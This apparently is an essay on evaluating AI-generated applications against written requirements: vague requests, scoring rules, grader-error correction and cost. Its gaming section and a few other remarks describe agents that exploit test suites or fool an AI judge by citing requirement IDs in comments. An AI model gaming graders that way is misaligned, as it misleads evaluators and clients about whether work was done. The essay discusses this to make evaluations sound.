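Non-functional requirements need a number and the conditions under which it applies. "Under two seconds" means little unless the specification also names the computer. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) scores generated applications on both functional and non-functional requirements, and its task descriptions state what the application should do but not how to build it.

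### Vague requests and credit for asking

Real requests are often too short to specify every detail. In *WebCraftBench*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) collected 369 requests that people had made for web applications. The median length was 105 characters, and annotators judged 63.4 percent of the requests not fully specified.

An evaluator should decide how to treat gaps in the specification before seeing any code. If two competent readers would interpret a request differently, a program that follows either reading should pass. TestJack excuses the omission of a requirement the prompt never states if most models omitted it. This is less fair because the verdict depends on which models are tested.

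Guessing at requirements is harder to justify when the agent can ask the client. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from freelance jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent reads an incomplete request, questions an AI that plays the client, and then builds the software without further help. In a separate run that starts from the same conversation, the agent answers questions about what the client wants. The runs are separate because a question could reveal a requirement that the agent had missed.

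| Share of tasks that passed every test | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Agent could not ask questions | 6% | 5% |
| Agent could ask questions | 49% | 39% |
| Agent received all the requirements | 75% | 71% |

The first increase probably exaggerates how much the agents learned about the client's business, because the tests also depend on technical details, such as how to start the program. The agents may have been able to get some of these details only by asking. The remaining gap of 26 to 32 points is better evidence that agents fail to ask about important requirements or misunderstand the answers.

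Credit for asking questions should depend on what the agent learned, because an agent rewarded for each question could ask about everything. This credit also can't replace a check of the code. For each of the nine models tested, 6.1 to 7.8 percent of the requirements were explained correctly by the agent but not met by its software.

### Checks that accept different designs

For each demand the specification leaves open, Aggarwal and Hu have their AI judges describe a reasonable fix that would not meet it. A benchmark's designers could write these fixes and run their tests on them before publishing the benchmark.

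Li and colleagues did something close to this. Their tests had to accept a reference solution and an equivalent program built differently, and reject a program that deliberately broke one requirement. This is good practice, but each task had only one faulty program, so the faulty programs cover only 100 of the 512 requirements. For the other 412, the tests rejected the unfinished starting code, which is much easier than catching a subtle mistake.

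An evaluation can also stay neutral about design by checking the software through its user interface. In *Vibe Code Bench*, Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) have an AI agent click through each generated application in a browser, so function names and button positions don't matter. They test a feature only if it appears in the specification or if a qualified engineer would see that it clearly follows. They do prescribe the main programming tools, because applications built without that restriction varied too much to grade consistently.

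A browser agent can fail to find a working button. Liu and colleagues therefore separate exploring an application from judging it. Their testing agent doesn't know the acceptance criteria and tries to use as much of the application as it can, while a program records which code runs. Another agent then compares this record with the criteria. If the testing agent never reached a feature, the record at least shows which code did not run.

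Every check should also run again after each change, along with the regression tests, as Feng and colleagues require at every stage of FeatureLoop. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69.2 percent of the requirements missing from the first request emerged in the first quarter of the conversation, so nearly a third came later. The evaluator also has to remove outdated checks, because once the bookkeeper asks for semicolons instead of commas, a check for commas will fail every correct program.

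### Conformance and the causes of failure

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) proposes a measure called conformance for AI-written code. An evaluator calculates the share of the task's security requirements that the program meets and records where the code implements each one. If 20 requirements apply to a login service and the code satisfies 17, its conformance is 85 percent, and a reviewer can go straight to the lines that implement each of the 17. The definition could also apply to other kinds of requirements.

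Farinha shows that agents can supply the traces, but does not calculate conformance. In one experiment, 27 of 28 programs cited requirements by their identifiers, 468 times in total. For 15 requirements that each call for a single safeguard, 95 percent of the citations were in files that contained that safeguard. Farinha found the safeguards by searching the text, so some of them may not work.

The experiments tested whether agents write more secure code when given security requirements along with the task. On 59 short Python tasks, the share that passed every security test rose from 44.1 to 78.0 percent, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Farinha had chosen a different measure in advance, the number of tasks that passed both the security and the functional tests, and this rose only from 12 to 18 (p = 0.109).

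The other benchmark tests 28 web services with real exploits. Among the services that worked, the share that withstood every attack rose from 65 percent (17 of 26) without the requirements to 86 percent (18 of 21) with them. Only one more service was both working and secure, and most of the rise came from having five fewer working services. Each experiment also used one model and one attempt per task, and the requirements came from Farinha's own manual.

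The most useful part of the study is its account of why code can still fail after the agent has received the requirements.

| Cause | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agent implemented a stated requirement badly | An input check rejected every valid expression |
| Coverage | The list had no requirement for the weakness | None of the 41 requirements for one service dealt with search patterns that an attacker can make extremely slow |
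| Oracle | The test rejected code that met the requirements | A test used the password "pass1", but the program demanded at least eight characters |

These causes call for different remedies, namely a better agent, a longer list or a corrected test. An ordinary benchmark score combines all three.

The password example is debatable because the task never asked for a minimum length. A client might see the rule as an unrequested change and consider the test correct. Farinha found seven conflicts of this kind in the Python tasks but could cite a source against the test in only one, which is a good reason to record where each requirement comes from.

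### What benchmarks scored by requirement have found

*JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets 2,596 criteria for 100 web applications, based on interviews with more than 30 practitioners at the retailer JD.com. Some criteria are mandatory because a user cannot finish the main job unless the application meets them. A core task passes if the code meets every mandatory criterion and at least 80 percent of all the task's criteria. An application succeeds if it runs and all its core tasks pass.

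Five models averaged 87.7 percent on individual tasks, but only 51.5 percent of their applications succeeded. Much of this gap comes from requiring several core tasks to pass together. Core tasks passed about 80 percent of the time, so three would all pass only 51 percent of the time if their failures were independent. The gap still matters to users. One financial dashboard scored 90 percent even though it changed a negative transfer to a positive one and carried it through to the confirmation page.

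The results also varied between runs. Each model built each application three times, and in 48.6 percent of cases some attempts succeeded and others failed. An AI graded each attempt separately, which may have caused some of this variation. Its grades matched people's on 83.5 percent of individual criteria, but nobody has checked its grades for whole applications.

Newer models do better on Vibe Code Bench, which scores workflows such as signing up, writing a post and commenting on it. In March, Tran and colleagues reported a top score of 61.8 percent. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 83.5 percent on 3 December. The improvement is probably larger than the difference between these scores, because Vals AI raised the pass mark in November from 90 to 100 percent of a workflow's steps. When it regraded existing applications under the new rules, all scores fell.

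Appearance is a poor guide to whether an application meets its requirements. In one part of *WebRISE*, a Qwen model scored 80.8 out of 100 for visual quality but met only 19.2 percent of the requirements. The best model, GPT-5.5, met 66.3 percent in its best setting. Liu and colleagues likewise found that no model led on looks, usability and requirements together. Their scores agreed with human preferences in 85.3 percent of 197 comparisons. In one of the disagreements, a person preferred a polished application that crashed during its main function to a plainer one that worked.

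### Three ways to score the CSV export

After checking which requirements a program meets, an evaluator has to turn the results into a score. For example, Program C meets all the shop's requirements except speed. Program D meets all of them except the filter, so it exports every order the shop has ever taken. Suppose the filter, the quotation marks and the unchanged JSON export are mandatory, because a failure in any of them gives somebody wrong or unusable data.

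| | Program A | Program B | Program C | Program D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements not met | Quotation marks, speed | None | Speed | Filter |
| Share of requirements met | 67% | 100% | 83% | 83% |
| All or nothing | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Mandatory requirements as a gate | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

All three rules rank B first, but they rank the others differently. The share gives C and D the same score, although the shop could use C's file and would have to throw D's away. All-or-nothing scoring gives A, C and D the same result. It is also very strict when the list is long, since a program with a 98 percent chance of meeting each of 50 independent requirements would pass only 36 percent of the time.

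A pass/fail test of whether a program meets every mandatory requirement fits the shop's needs best, provided that somebody chooses those requirements before seeing the programs. The evaluation should also report the share of requirements met, which shows how much work remains.

The evaluation also needs a carefully chosen threshold for counting a task as successful, because the threshold affects the success rate. On 30 of Qiao and colleagues' applications, the average success rate was 58.2 percent when core tasks had to meet 75 percent of their criteria, 50.9 percent when they had to meet 80 percent, and 44.9 percent when they had to meet 90 percent.

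Sometimes the evidence doesn't support either verdict. Suppose the specification doesn't say which computer has to export 10,000 orders in under two seconds, and Program C takes 1.7 seconds on a developer's laptop but three seconds on the bookkeeper's old PC. The right verdict on speed is "undetermined". C's share lies between 83 and 100 percent and its all-or-nothing result is unknown, but it still passes the gate.

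Many benchmarks, including WebRISE, give no credit for a check that the testing agent couldn't reach. This is fair if the application prevented the agent from reaching it, but not if the agent made a mistake in navigating.

Leaving out the programs that a benchmark cannot assess can also mislead. In Farinha's experiment with web services, the benchmark could not assess the security of 10 of the 28 programs written with requirements and 5 of the 28 written without them. The stricter programs had often refused the inputs that the attacks needed. Among the programs it could assess, 17 percent were insecure with the requirements and 39 percent without. If we include the undetermined programs, the insecure share could be anywhere from 11 to 46 percent with the requirements and from 32 to 50 percent without. These ranges overlap, so the benefit of the requirements is less certain than it appears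 from the assessed programs alone.

### Correcting a pass rate for grader error

Test suites, AI judges and people all make mistakes when they grade code. Let p be the share of solutions that pass, t the share that are really good, a the share of bad solutions that pass and b the share of good solutions that fail. The passes consist of good solutions that the grader accepts and bad ones that it misses:

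p = t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a

Solving for the true rate gives

t = (p − a) / (1 − a − b)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends correcting the observed pass rate for evaluation errors, using a formula from 1978. Suppose 60% of solutions pass, and the evaluation passes 25% of bad solutions and fails 10% of good ones. The true share of good solutions is then (0.60 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25 − 0.10), or about 0.54. Out of 1,000 solutions, about 538 are good. About 485 of those pass, as do about 115 of the 462 bad ones, for a total of 600.

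With these error rates, the raw rate is too high when fewer than 71 percent of solutions are good (a ÷ (a + b)) and too low when more are, because false failures then outnumber false passes.

TestJack's 34.4 percent is the share of passing patches that are bad (Yao and colleagues rejected 1,545 of 4,487), so it would be a mistake to use it as *a*, the share of bad patches that pass. In the example above, 19 percent of the passing patches are bad, although *a* is 25 percent.

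To find a, we divide the 1,545 by the total number of bad patches, including those that failed. If no good patch failed, 5,920 of the 8,862 attempts were bad and a was about 26 percent. The formula then gives a true rate of 33 percent, the same as Yao and colleagues' adjusted figure. Using 34.4 percent for a would give 25 percent. Some good patches probably failed because of overspecified tests, in which case a was somewhat higher than 26 percent and the true rate was higher than 33 percent.

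An evaluator can estimate a and b by having people grade a sample of solutions, but this adds uncertainty. Suppose the 0.60 comes from 500 solutions, and people have also graded 100 good and 100 bad ones. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95 percent interval of about 43 to 64 percent for the true rate. The interval for the raw rate is only 56 to 64 percent, but it doesn't account for the grader's mistakes.

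*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because 1 − a − b is close to zero. If a is 0.45 and b is 0.40, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate changes the corrected rate by almost seven percentage points.

The error rates must also describe the same unit as the pass rate, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out. Qiao and colleagues measured their grader's accuracy on single criteria, so that figure cannot correct the success rate for whole applications. An evaluator also should not assume that the error rates are the same for every agent, because an agent trained against a test suite may produce more bad solutions that pass it.

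Improving the grader is better than correcting for its errors afterwards, but the improvement has to address both false failures and false passes. Vals AI has a second AI judge review every failed check, which should reduce false failures. It describes no similar review of passed checks, so the false passes remain.

### Counting the cost of review and repair

Vals AI reports what each model costs to run and how long it takes. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $22.13 per application, while GPT-6.2 Sol costs $3.23 and scores only four points lower. These figures exclude the work of the people who have to check and repair the result, so Sol may not be the better value it looks like.

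If an engineer costs $100 an hour and needs an hour to bring Fable's application up to the requirements but an hour and a quarter for Sol's, the totals are about $122 and $128. The extra fifteen minutes of repair is enough to cancel a sevenfold difference in the price of AI use. An evaluation should therefore record the full cost of reaching a version that meets the mandatory requirements, including AI use, human review, repairs and rejected attempts.

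The most practical objection to the evaluation is its cost. Running the checks is fairly cheap. Vals AI spends about $2 to grade an application, after cutting the cost by 85 to 90 percent in November. Writing and reviewing the requirements takes more human effort, but evaluators can reuse one list for every agent that attempts the task.

AI can do some of the preparation. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) used agents to build benchmark tasks from plain-language descriptions, at an average of $0.79 and 36 minutes each. Of the 198 tasks, 180 met all the researchers' criteria. These were conventional tasks, such as fixing a bug until a test passes, so lists of requirements may cost more to prepare. People still have to check the results, because 6 of the 40 tasks inspected more closely had defective checking scripts.

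### Disputes, giveaways and gaming

People will disagree about some requirements however carefully the list is written. In JoyFrontBench, two reviewers examined every specification and a third settled their disagreements. An evaluator can publish the scores with and without any requirements that remain in dispute. If the two sets of scores rank the agents differently, the evaluation hasn't established which agent is better.

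Vague terms are easier to define in advance. When Bouzenia and Pradel asked a general-purpose agent to collect bugs, one session counted style changes as bugs, while another counted only faulty behaviour. Their own system defines such terms once, before the search begins. For example, it defines a "popular" project as one with at least 100 stars on GitHub.

A specification could give away the solution if it dictates names, algorithms or the order of the steps, because the agent then only has to transcribe it. But a full description of the desired behaviour still leaves the agent plenty of work. GPT-5.6 Luna failed a quarter of the SWE-Clar tasks even with complete requirements.

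If a checklist is published, agents and the companies that train them may aim at the items on it. This is less of a problem for requirements than for tests, because the client wants the agent to meet the requirements. The shop can publish the rule that values with commas need quotation marks but keep its test addresses secret, so that a program that handles only "12 High Street, Leeds" will fail. *AgentSWE* (2026) similarly gives the agent a few public examples and evaluates it on cases it has not seen.

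Liu and colleagues keep their whole dataset private to prevent leaks, but this also means outsiders cannot check whether the criteria are fair. A reasonable compromise is to publish the requirements and, after each round, retire the hidden cases and release them for anyone to inspect.

An agent could also game an AI grader. In 2 of 371 security verdicts in Farinha's study, the AI judge's stated reason for a pass was that a code comment contained the requirement's identifier. Nobody had tried to fool the judge, but an agent could learn to cite requirements in comments instead of meeting them. The grader should use a trace only to find the relevant code, and should base its verdict on the results of running that code.

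### Where tests or code volume are enough

Tests alone work well when they can check nearly everything that matters, as with a sorting function or a program translated into another language that must reproduce the original's output exactly. They are also adequate for catching regressions during daily work, when a quick, imperfect warning is more useful than a thorough report a week later. A developer comparing two versions of the same agent can often rely on tests if the difference between the versions is large and neither has learned to exploit the tests.

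Code volume is useful for planning. A team that expects 40 pull requests a week instead of 20 needs more time for review, whether or not the code is any good.
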